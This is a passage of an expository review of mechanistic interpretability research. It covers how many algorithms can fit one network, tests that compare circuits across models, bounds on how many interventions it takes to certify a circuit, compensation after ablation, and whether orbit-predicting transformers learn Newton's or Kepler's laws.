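The experiments support this. In indirect object identification, a model must complete sentences such as "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben handed a key to" with the right name, in this case Anna. Sutter and colleagues found nonlinear maps that reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on this task in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm for the task to small trained models that can't do it.

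Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that the complexity of the map is informative. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. But the researchers know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Ambiguity has other sources besides nonlinear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR. They considered only explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the network was small enough for them to check nearly all of these using two common strategies.

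The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that fit together and match the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One unit can have several readings. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count activity above 0.25 as "on", and an AND gate if we raise that threshold to 0.75. Either reading can be part of a valid explanation if the later units fit it.

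The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network by swapping values. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms. After removing redundant variants, they still found 159 places where one of the two fitted perfectly, and each algorithm fitted somewhere.

Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so there were far fewer than 45,702 different algorithms. XOR also has only four input combinations, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

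The ambiguity increased with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made such a count for a large language model.

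### Comparing families of networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing a single explanation. In their terms, an interpretation is a high-level algorithm that describes a network, and its implementations are all the networks it describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. An evaluator can then compare two networks without writing down their algorithms. Sun and Toneva explain in their conference slides that if two networks share an interpretation, suitable changes to one should make it look like the other.

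Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate the result from samples:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the activity in a variant of the first network is closer to that in the network's other variant than to that in a variant of the second network. Do the same from the second network's side.
3. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of checks in which the network's own variant was closer.

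The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Of the 2n checks, s is the number in which a network's own variant is closer. If it is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer only half the time, s is n and the score is 1. The distance between two variants is based on linear predictivity in both directions.

The formula can also give a score of 1 to networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are nearly identical, while the second network's variants differ more from each other than from the first network. Variants of both networks are then always closer to the first network, so s is again n. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal this.

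Sun and Toneva first tested the method on six algorithms they had designed. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. The researchers turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with different sizes and weights but the same algorithm.

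Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between them and the other two algorithms. A score of 0.43 makes sense if the level of description isn't fixed, because the four algorithms are the same if we describe them only as "sort, then check" and different if we include how they check. For this reason, Sun and Toneva suggest treating congruity as a matter of degree.

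They then compared GPT-2 models with models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but shared design and training could also make models in one family similar. Comparing two models from the same family that use different circuits would be a better test. The researchers also couldn't explain some exceptions, such as the relatively high congruity between the 160-million-weight Pythia and the medium GPT-2.

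Their theorems support conclusions about difference more than sameness. If the two networks' representations are far enough apart, the interpretations must differ, provided that small changes in a circuit don't cause large changes in its representations. The bound on how much the interpretations can differ includes how much each one's implementations vary. If networks can implement an algorithm in very different ways, the bound may be too loose to be useful, even if the two networks' representations match perfectly.

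### If the level is left open

Sun and Toneva also prove that comparing interpretations is pointless if the evaluator can choose any level of description, because any two networks with the same outputs on a task then count as equivalent. The argument has three parts, and networks A and B illustrate each one.

The simplest description leaves out everything between input and output. At that level, A and B have the same description, "return x1 + x2".

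We can also build a third network that runs A and B side by side and averages their outputs, so it gives the same answers as they do. A and B are both valid descriptions of this network, since each describes one half of it. If sharing an implementation were enough to make two descriptions equivalent, A and B would be equivalent.

The last part concerns networks with an unused component, such as B's second hidden unit. In principle, a single number can store any list of numbers, roughly by interleaving their digits, as 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, so an unused component has room for a coded copy of another network's entire internal state. If both networks have an unused component, a one-to-one translation between them exists however differently they work.

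Sun and Toneva conclude that an interpretation must refer to a fixed set of variables. In their method, the changes used to make the variants determine the level of description. An evaluator who changes only parts outside a circuit treats everything in the circuit as part of the mechanism. Deciding which parts can safely be changed requires separate interventions.

### Restrict the maps, ask for less, or accept several explanations

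One response is to restrict the alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that their result doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, and most researchers already use those. It is less clear that linear maps are the right choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports complaints that they are too permissive and that they are too strict. It describes small networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but reports that no pretrained large language model was known to store a variable of an algorithm nonlinearly. This gives the restriction some support in language models, but A and B show that linear maps can still fit two algorithms to one network.

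Another response is to require the smallest explanation. This helps with B, where we can drop the second hidden unit and are left with early addition, while A needs both of its units. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in the XOR case. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable in general. They suggest instead that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

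We could also accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting several explanations reasonable for someone who only needs to predict or control a network, as long as they state that goal.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose treating the level of description as a hypothesis to test in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The evaluator repeats the analysis on other training runs, model sizes or tasks, and checks which parts of the explanation still hold. In some earlier studies, the algorithm stayed much the same as a model was trained or scaled up, while the components that carried it out changed. That would favour describing those models at the level of the algorithm.

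The best level of description also depends on the question, so stability alone isn't enough to choose one. McCracken and colleagues' description can be used to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger p, without considering how each circle works. But predicting which sums will fail if the network is damaged requires distinguishing clock from pizza. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for some differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

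## Telling mechanisms apart by intervening inside

Removing all but one circle distinguished pizza networks from clock networks because the researchers already knew what each algorithm would do with only one circle. An evaluator studying a less familiar network needs to know whether interventions can settle a claim and, if so, how many are needed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a general answer in the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*.

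### How far a claim is from being false

An experiment here consists of actions. Each action sets some of the system's internal activity, lets the system run, and records part of what happens. A mechanism θ determines how likely each result of an action a is, and we can write this distribution as P(a, θ). For a claim that is true of θ, the information distance is

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL( P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′) ) ].

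Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials in which the evaluator takes action a. The KL divergence now measures how strongly a result favours θ over θ′ on average. So D* is the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to exclude, when the evaluator divides the trials among the actions as well as possible.

If D* is zero, some false alternative produces the same data or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, and no amount of data helps. If D* is positive, any test that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α, and is sure to assert it eventually when it is true, needs on average at least

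ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With an error rate of 5% and D* = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 interventions. The formula makes sense because a 5% error rate requires data about 20 times as likely under the true mechanism as under the nearest false one. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and each trial contributes D* to it on average.

He and colleagues also describe a test that needs no advance knowledge of the mechanism and reaches this minimum as α approaches zero. At ordinary error rates, their tests require several times the minimum.

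For example, suppose the only candidates are networks A and B, and the claim is that the output needs the second hidden unit. If the evaluator sees only answers, D* is zero. If the evaluator sets that unit to zero and uses an instrument that is right 90% of the time to check whether the output changed, D* is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. The minimum is then 1.7 trials, and two readings that agree are enough, since they multiply the odds by 81.

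### A loop and a chain with the same output

He and colleagues built a pair of noisy networks that differ much more than A and B do. In the recurrent one, each of four units reads the other three and becomes active if an odd number of them are active. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. The input is the starting value of the first unit. The evaluator reads the output two updates later, from the first unit of the recurrent network and the third unit of the chain.

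The outputs match because two updates return the network to its input. If an active unit is written as −1 and an inactive one as +1, a unit that makes no errors holds the product of its inputs. If the units start as s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, then after one update units 2, 3 and 4 hold s₁s₃s₄, s₁s₂s₄ and s₁s₂s₃. After the second update, unit 1 holds the product of these, which is s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄². Every square is 1, so this equals s₁, and the same holds for the other units.

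Both networks also make mistakes. The recurrent network's units are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time, and with their combined errors, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time. Each link of the chain copies correctly 69.7% of the time. Two links in a row also reproduce the input 57.8% of the time, including the cases where both links make an error and the errors cancel.

The two networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. Nothing feeds into the chain's first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit loses nothing.

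D* is therefore zero for an evaluator who sets the input and reads the output after two updates. Comparing outputs after one or three updates would reveal a difference. But for any delay the evaluator chooses, a feed-forward network with no integrated information can match the recurrent one at that delay. This network needs a separate copy of all the units for each update, so a match after two updates takes 12 units.

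Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the recurrent network from the chain. After one update, unit 2 of the chain holds a copy of unit 1, while unit 2 of the recurrent network depends on units 1, 3 and 4. If units 3 and 4 start out alike, both networks usually give unit 2 the value of unit 1, so the trial provides little evidence. If they start out different, the recurrent network usually gives unit 2 the opposite value. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, a trial provides about 0.17 nats of evidence, averaged over all starting states, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

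These numbers are small because the evaluator only has to choose between two known systems. Establishing the integrated information of an unknown network is much harder. For another four-unit network, He and colleagues needed a median of 39,000 recorded updates to certify a value above 1.004 bits, although their test assumed the wiring was known.

### What one unrecorded unit hides

Suppose the evaluator can set all four units of the recurrent network but record only three of them, one update later. Each unit updates independently, so the fourth unit's reliability affects only its own next value, which the evaluator doesn't record. Networks can then give identical data even though their integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits, when the largest value possible for four units is 1.21 bits.

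By the constancy rule, these data can't determine the integrated information. In the worst case, when all four units are exactly equally reliable, a confidence interval that covers the right value 95% of the time has to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however large the sample. For three recorded units with reliabilities of 78%, 80% and 83%, the minimum width is about 0.30 bits if we leave out exact ties.

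Waiting for a second update solves the problem in this network, because by then the hidden unit has affected the others. With two hidden units, waiting isn't enough. A unit's fidelity ranges from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (no errors). In the five-unit version of the network, hidden units with fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give exactly the same recordings as hidden units with 0.50 and 0.64, because only the product of the two fidelities, 0.32 in both cases, affects the recorded units.

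Setting one of the hidden units lets the evaluator distinguish mechanisms that otherwise match exactly. But in the example He and colleagues computed, the best test has an advantage of only about 0.018 per trial, so the evaluator has to repeat the intervention many times to detect the difference.

### A large margin can still be expensive

A claim that a quantity exceeds a threshold can be hard to establish, even when the true value is well above the threshold, if small changes in the system can make the quantity jump. To compute integrated information, one selects the cut that loses the least information per severed connection, then reports that cut's total loss. In one of the paper's networks, two cuts each lose 0.089 bits per connection. One severs three connections and loses 0.27 bits in total, and the other severs ten and loses 0.89. A tiny change in one unit's reliability determines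 which cut is selected.

Just past the jump, integrated information exceeds 0.5 bits by 0.39, but the evaluator still has to rule out a very similar network whose value is below 0.5. If h is the distance to the jump on a logarithmic scale of reliability, D* is about 0.594h². A 5% error rate therefore requires at least about 50,000 recorded updates at h = 0.01 and about 5 million at h = 0.001, even though the margin is the same in both cases.

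### Swapping activity between two inputs

The number of components that carry an answer, which interests people who study language models, also jumps. He et al. measure it with interchange interventions, which replace components' activity with activity from a second input, the donor, as in causal abstraction. The evaluator checks only whether the network now gives the donor's answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of components whose replacement produces that answer in more than a chosen share of trials, such as 90%.

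An evaluator runs each network on the input (3, 5) and replaces hidden units' values with those from the donor input (10, 1), whose sum is 11. In network B, replacing the first unit changes the output to 11. In network A, replacing only the first unit gives 15 and replacing only the second gives 4, so the evaluator has to replace both to get 11. The circuit size is therefore 1 in B and 2 in A. This difference depends on counting individual units, since a single direction in A's hidden layer also carries the sum.

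He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to read binary digits and report whether the number of ones so far is odd. To test a network, the evaluator might let it read 110, replace the values of some units with those from a donor run that read 100, and then continue with 010. The original digits contain three ones, but the donor's version contains two, so the swap succeeds if the network answers "even". All 30 networks were 100% accurate on the original task. At a 90% threshold for swap success, ten networks needed two units swapped, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

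The researchers also compared six language models that share the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five were trained with the same recipe and differed only in the random seed. The task was indirect object identification, and the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. The researchers made swaps only at the last position of the prompt.

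| Model | Success with the best two heads | With the best three | Heads needed at 90% | At 95% | Layers of the smallest set at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
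| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

He et al. summarise such results as "same accuracy, different circuit". I think that overstates the difference between the five seeds. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so only their layers can be compared, and in four of the five models the heads are in the same layers. Whether a model needs two heads or three at the 95% threshold depends on whether its best pair scores slightly above or below it. In one model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The original GPT-2 is a clearer case of a different circuit, because no pair of its heads comes close to 90%.

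### Why one working circuit is cheaper to establish than a minimum

The statement that a circuit consists of exactly three heads combines two claims. The first is that some set of three heads is enough. One such set proves this, so the number of interventions needed depends on how far the best set's success rate is above the threshold. If the best set succeeds in 94% of trials and the threshold is 90%, D* is 0.0102 and the minimum is 293 interventions. If it succeeds in 91%, D* is 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200.

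The second claim is that no smaller set is enough, and the evaluator has to test every smaller set to establish it. Most are easy to reject. If a head could change the answer 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row with a probability of only 1%, so two failures are enough to exclude it at a 5% error rate. But there are many sets to exclude, as the audit of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 336 heads on multiple-choice questions shows:

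| Claim | Sets to test | Interventions used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some set of three heads is enough | One that works | 160 |
| No single head is enough | 336 | 672 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 56,280 | 112,560 |

An evaluator who searches many candidate sets for one that works has to allow for the possibility that the best one looks good by chance. Relying on the measured success rates alone led to claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with samples of 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000.

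He and colleagues avoid this by taking a weighted average of the evidence for all candidates and asserting the claim only when the average is high enough. They fix each candidate's weight when the search proposes it, and count only evidence collected afterwards. The amount of extra evidence this requires depends on how early the search finds a working set, not on how many sets exist, which can be as many as 10²⁶.

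They applied this to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. Before the main tests, they registered each claim with a prediction of how many interventions it would take to certify. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which they had designed to be right 80% of the time. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, they established the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold. The circuit for naming a country's capital had two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

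The researchers registered only claims that a pilot study had already supported, so the 220 successes don't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true. The claims also cover only which heads carry the answer at the last position of the prompt, not how the model worked it out.

### Testing a circuit that somebody has already proposed

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) considers the simpler problem of measuring how well a proposed circuit or simplified model performs under interventions. The method gives a range for this performance that remains valid even if the evaluator checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because each extra look is another chance to be misled.

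Asiaee tested proposed circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The evaluator restores a circuit's activity on a corrupted prompt, and the score is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returns. Certifying an average score of at least 90% took 102 trials for a 13-head circuit and 110 for a three-head circuit. Certifying at least 95% took 357 and 840 trials, respectively. With a cruder statistical method, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 trials even for 90%.

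He and colleagues also found three heads that are enough in this model, but theirs are different heads, in layers 7 and 8. Asiaee's are "name movers", which copy the name into the answer and which earlier researchers had located in layers 9 and 10. Both results can be right, since one test swaps activity between two valid prompts and the other repairs a damaged one. Any description of "the circuit" for this task therefore has to specify which test defines it.

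Scores also depend on how severe the interventions are. Asiaee simplified a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a layer, then swapped each of these at random between two images. One simplified network agreed with the original in 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that the paper addresses estimation, not identification, meaning that it measures a score accurately but doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

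He and colleagues go further by testing whether any circuit of a given size exists and calculating the minimum resources any valid test would need. But they don't solve the identification problem either, because a certified set of heads can be consistent with many accounts of what those heads do.

An evaluator can also list several accounts and choose interventions for which they predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, repeat this until the remaining accounts make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. If the true account was on the list, those predictions are correct.

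One test of the method used image classifiers trained on digits whose ink colour always matched their size, so that a network could use either shape or colour. Certifying what a network responded to took an average of 13.6 edits per image. But when a network bypassed an internal unit that all the candidate accounts relied on, none of those accounts was correct, and the certificates covering that unit could be wrong without any sign of it. Checking the certificates with 20 random interventions exposed 69% of these cases.

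### Components that compensate for a deletion

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means deleting a component and seeing how much worse the network performs. This can be misleading in large language models, where deleting an important component may have little effect because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads across several models, though the amount varied from head to head.

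Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts oppose the component all the time, rather than switching on when it is deleted, and that deletion ends the opposition. Two made-up networks show why one deletion can't settle this. In both, a component contributes 10 to the output. In the first, another part always subtracts half of the component's contribution, and the rest of the network adds 5. In the second, a backup adds 5 whenever the component's contribution is below 6. Deleting the component lowers the output from 10 to 5 in both networks.

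| Component's contribution | Output with constant opposition | Output with a backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (intact) | 10 | 10 |
| 5 (halved) | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0 (deleted) | 5 | 5 |

Deleting the component gives the same result in both networks, but halving it tells them apart.

Ahmad and colleagues used such partial interventions on four language models that judged statements true or false. They found one or two neurons per model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons by different amounts and measured the response of 81 later components. In 68 of them, the response followed a sloping straight line; 52 of these components opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three strengths of intervention predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

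This is good evidence that some compensation is always present, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that self-repair has a single explanation. The components came from a set chosen for their connection to words about truth and falsity. The straight line holds only within the normal range of activity, and the researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out other smooth curves.

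Deleting a neuron can mean setting it to zero or setting it to its average. The results show that these two methods remove different amounts of the signal, and that the amounts vary from prompt to prompt. Two evaluators who both say they deleted the same neuron may therefore have run different experiments.

A certificate doesn't correct for compensation, because it covers only the score the evaluator measures while the rest of the network responds to the intervention.

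### What an effect leaves open

Even a large effect may not show what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, whether changing it affects behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it carries out. In their zebra finch example, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. This suggests that sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, though an evaluator who had only the first result might conclude that the region produces the song.

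Combining interventions can narrow down the possible mechanisms. In mice, a region in both halves of the brain is active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the animal had to move. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that each side can maintain the movement plan alone and restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself.

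Steering, which means pushing internal activity in some direction to change the output, can succeed without locating the mechanism. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to network B, with incoming weights of zero and an outgoing weight of 1. The unit holds 0 for every input, so it contributes nothing to the output. But setting it to 2 raises the output from 8 to 10, as reliably as changing the unit that normally computes the answer. An interchange intervention on the added unit wouldn't change the output, because the donor's value for it is also 0.

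Steering can also have effects that the evaluator doesn't measure. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) treats each intervention as a partial measurement whose result depends on how strong the intervention is and what else the evaluator changes. In a model that tracked two hidden processes, steering could improve the estimate of one while disturbing the estimate of the other. An evaluator who checked only the first estimate would have judged the steering successful.

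The size of an intervention matters because the effects of small changes may not predict the effects of large ones. In one of Erramilli's experiments, estimates based on very small changes explained 82% of the variation in the effects of larger ones. Multiplying all the estimates by a single correction factor raised this to 96%. When one component backs up another, no such factor is enough, because the effect of changing both isn't the sum of the separate effects. The evaluator then has to change both together and test the resulting predictions on interventions not used in the fit.

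## What may be claimed about internal structure

Interventions reduce the number of systems that could have produced an evaluator's data, but they rarely leave only one. The case against claiming too much is a short argument:

1. The claim is true of system s and false of system t.
2. The evidence would be the same whichever of the two the evaluator had tested.
3. So the evidence alone gives no reason to think that the system is s rather than t.

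Like an answer that two hypotheses predict equally well, such evidence leaves the odds between the two systems unchanged.

Such evidence can support the claim if it rules out other systems. Suppose the candidates are network A, network B and a network C that outputs only x1, each with probability 1/3. The claim is that the output needs the second hidden unit, which is true only of A. A single answer of 8 to the input (3, 5) excludes C and raises the probability of the claim from 1/3 to 1/2. Further correct sums won't change that probability.

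The first premise fails if the claim is general enough to be true of both systems, and the second fails if the evaluator gets a finer projection. The rival t also has to be a serious candidate. Hayes-Roth objected to Anderson that proving a mimic exists doesn't make it plausible.

### Simplicity, training and differences that never show

One reply is that we can have good reasons to favour one system before any test. If a training method produces s 99 times out of 100 and t once, the odds in favour of s are 99 to 1 both before and after the test. The claim that the system is s is then fairly safe, but it rests on knowledge of the training method, not on the test.

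Simplicity is a weaker reason for claiming a particular internal structure unless something in the training favours it. A penalty on large weights, for example, is a reason to expect small weights. But Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network that draws a symmetrical skull, and the network didn't use the symmetry, even though that would be the simplest guess about how it works.

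A difference in internal structure doesn't matter if it will never show in anything anyone does with the system. Usually, though, we know only that it hasn't shown so far. It may show on new inputs, after damage to the weights or after further training.

Further training separated Lehman and Stanley's networks, and we can check by hand that it also separates A and B. Give both networks one step of gradient descent on a single example, the input (1, 0) with a target of 2, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Before this step, both compute x1 + x2. Afterwards they compute:

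- network A: 1.31 x1 + x2
- network B: 1.21 x1 + 1.1 x2

For the input (0, 1), which wasn't in the training example, A still outputs 1 but B now outputs 1.1. In B, x1 and x2 pass through the same output weight, so changing that weight for one changes it for the other.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used further training to test a claim about world models, which are internal accounts of the state of the world and how it changes. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions.

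A network that used Newtonian mechanics would need to know the relative positions, velocities and masses of the bodies. These make up the state, and together they determine the next position. To find out whether the network relied on them, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, meaning how it tends to generalise from a few examples:

1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, and label 100 examples with it.
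2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, and record what it predicts for new trajectories.
3. Repeat this with 100 made-up quantities.

If the network organises trajectories by their state, every copy should make similar predictions for trajectories in similar states. The standard of comparison was a simple model that received the true state. The network fell far short of this standard, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

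They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational forces. For the planets of our own solar system, it was given the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to five samples of the network's predictions. It found five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and none was Newton's law. The same procedure found Newton's law all five times when applied to predictions from a model that received the true state.

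Vafa and colleagues say the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. I don't think the formulas show this. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The formula above only gives values between 0.54 and 1, so it could hardly describe a force that falls with the square of the distance. But the results show that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law.

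When a star is far heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. By the constancy rule, the strength of the force therefore can't be determined from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly avoided this identifiability problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to determine the missing factor. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The results were nearly the same, this time with the formula m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance, so the missing mass doesn't explain the failure.

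### Does a low score mean there is no world model?

Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on networks trained to play Othello. These networks almost always chose legal moves. When fine-tuned to output the board, they often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. In the inductive-bias test, too, the networks treated two boards as more alike if they had the same legal moves. This makes sense because training rewards legal next moves. But the networks must track more than the current legal moves, since two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones a move later.

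The Othello scores, however, are hard to interpret. One measures how often a network makes the same prediction for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and the other how often it makes different predictions for different boards. A transformer trained on games learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without that training, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board. Yet the training hardly changed the first score and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62.

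Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between a combination of the two scores and performance on new tasks, and conclude that networks with better scores learn such tasks better. But they omit the signs of the correlations, and recalculating the accuracy correlations from their tables gives negative values of the same size, so networks with better scores did worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score. Even so, a low score is weak evidence that a network has no useful model of the board, and I would treat the corresponding score for orbits with similar caution.

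### Kepler instead of Newton

The network might predict orbits correctly by Newton's method, computing the force on the planet and the resulting change in its motion. It could also do so by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, following Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses.

For example, suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around its star, by 0.2 radians per time step, in units where the acceleration at this distance is 1. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). A simple version of Newton's method is

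next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (0.2)²

The acceleration is (−1, 0), towards the star, so the prediction is (0.9799, 0.1987). Moving 0.2 radians further around the circle gives (0.9801, 0.1987). An evaluator who saw only the predictions could easily miss the difference.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the method a network uses depends on how it is built. They first examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. Its data split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. The best linear formula for reading a coordinate from the tokens had an R² of 0.86, which turns a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. A network with positions this imprecise can't compute distances accurately,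 and it needs those distances to compute the force.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to recover from their own errors. They varied how many past positions a network could see, and used linear probes to look for the two kinds of quantities:

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
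| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, as in the example above. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse, a method less sensitive to noise. The networks given more positions also made better predictions, so an evaluator who ranked them by accuracy would have preferred the ones that look less Newtonian.

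Liu's blog post about this work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, concludes that transformers learn Kepler's laws rather than Newton's, and that many world models may do equally well when there is only one task. The conclusion about world models is well supported. The conclusion about Kepler's laws is less certain for the original transformer, because the probes for ellipses were used on networks with different inputs and simpler data.

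The probes also show only which quantities the networks encode, not which ones they use. When gravity has a known strength, two successive positions are in principle enough to calculate both the force and the ellipse, so the table shows which quantities a linear formula can recover most accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes reveal only implicit knowledge, and that researchers need to know in advance what to look for.

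An evaluator could look for a case where the two methods give different predictions. If something gives the planet a sudden push, Newton's method needs only two positions from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would for a while be mixing positions from two different orbits. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses doesn't help with chaotic motion.

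In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied how adding physics to training affects prediction. They kept the tokens but also trained a transformer to report physical quantities such as angular momentum. This improved its forecasts of orbits, even though the part that reports angular momentum plays no role in making them. But they found that better readouts of physical quantities don't automatically lead to better long-run forecasts, so a network can evidently get better at encoding a quantity without making better use of it.

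### Recurrence and consciousness

Some theories of consciousness require a particular causal structure. Integrated information theory, for example, implies that no feed-forward network has any experience. In 2019, Doerig and colleagues argued that we can't test such theories by observing behaviour. They called this the unfolding argument.

A recurrent network computes its activity h at each time step from its previous activity and the current input x:

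hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

We can unfold a recurrent network into a feed-forward one by giving each step its own copy of all the units, as in the feed-forward networks that can match He and colleagues' recurrent one. Every output stays the same, but the number of units grows with the number of steps. A recurrent network of 1,000 units that updates 100 times a second needs a feed-forward network of 360 million units to match its behaviour for an hour.

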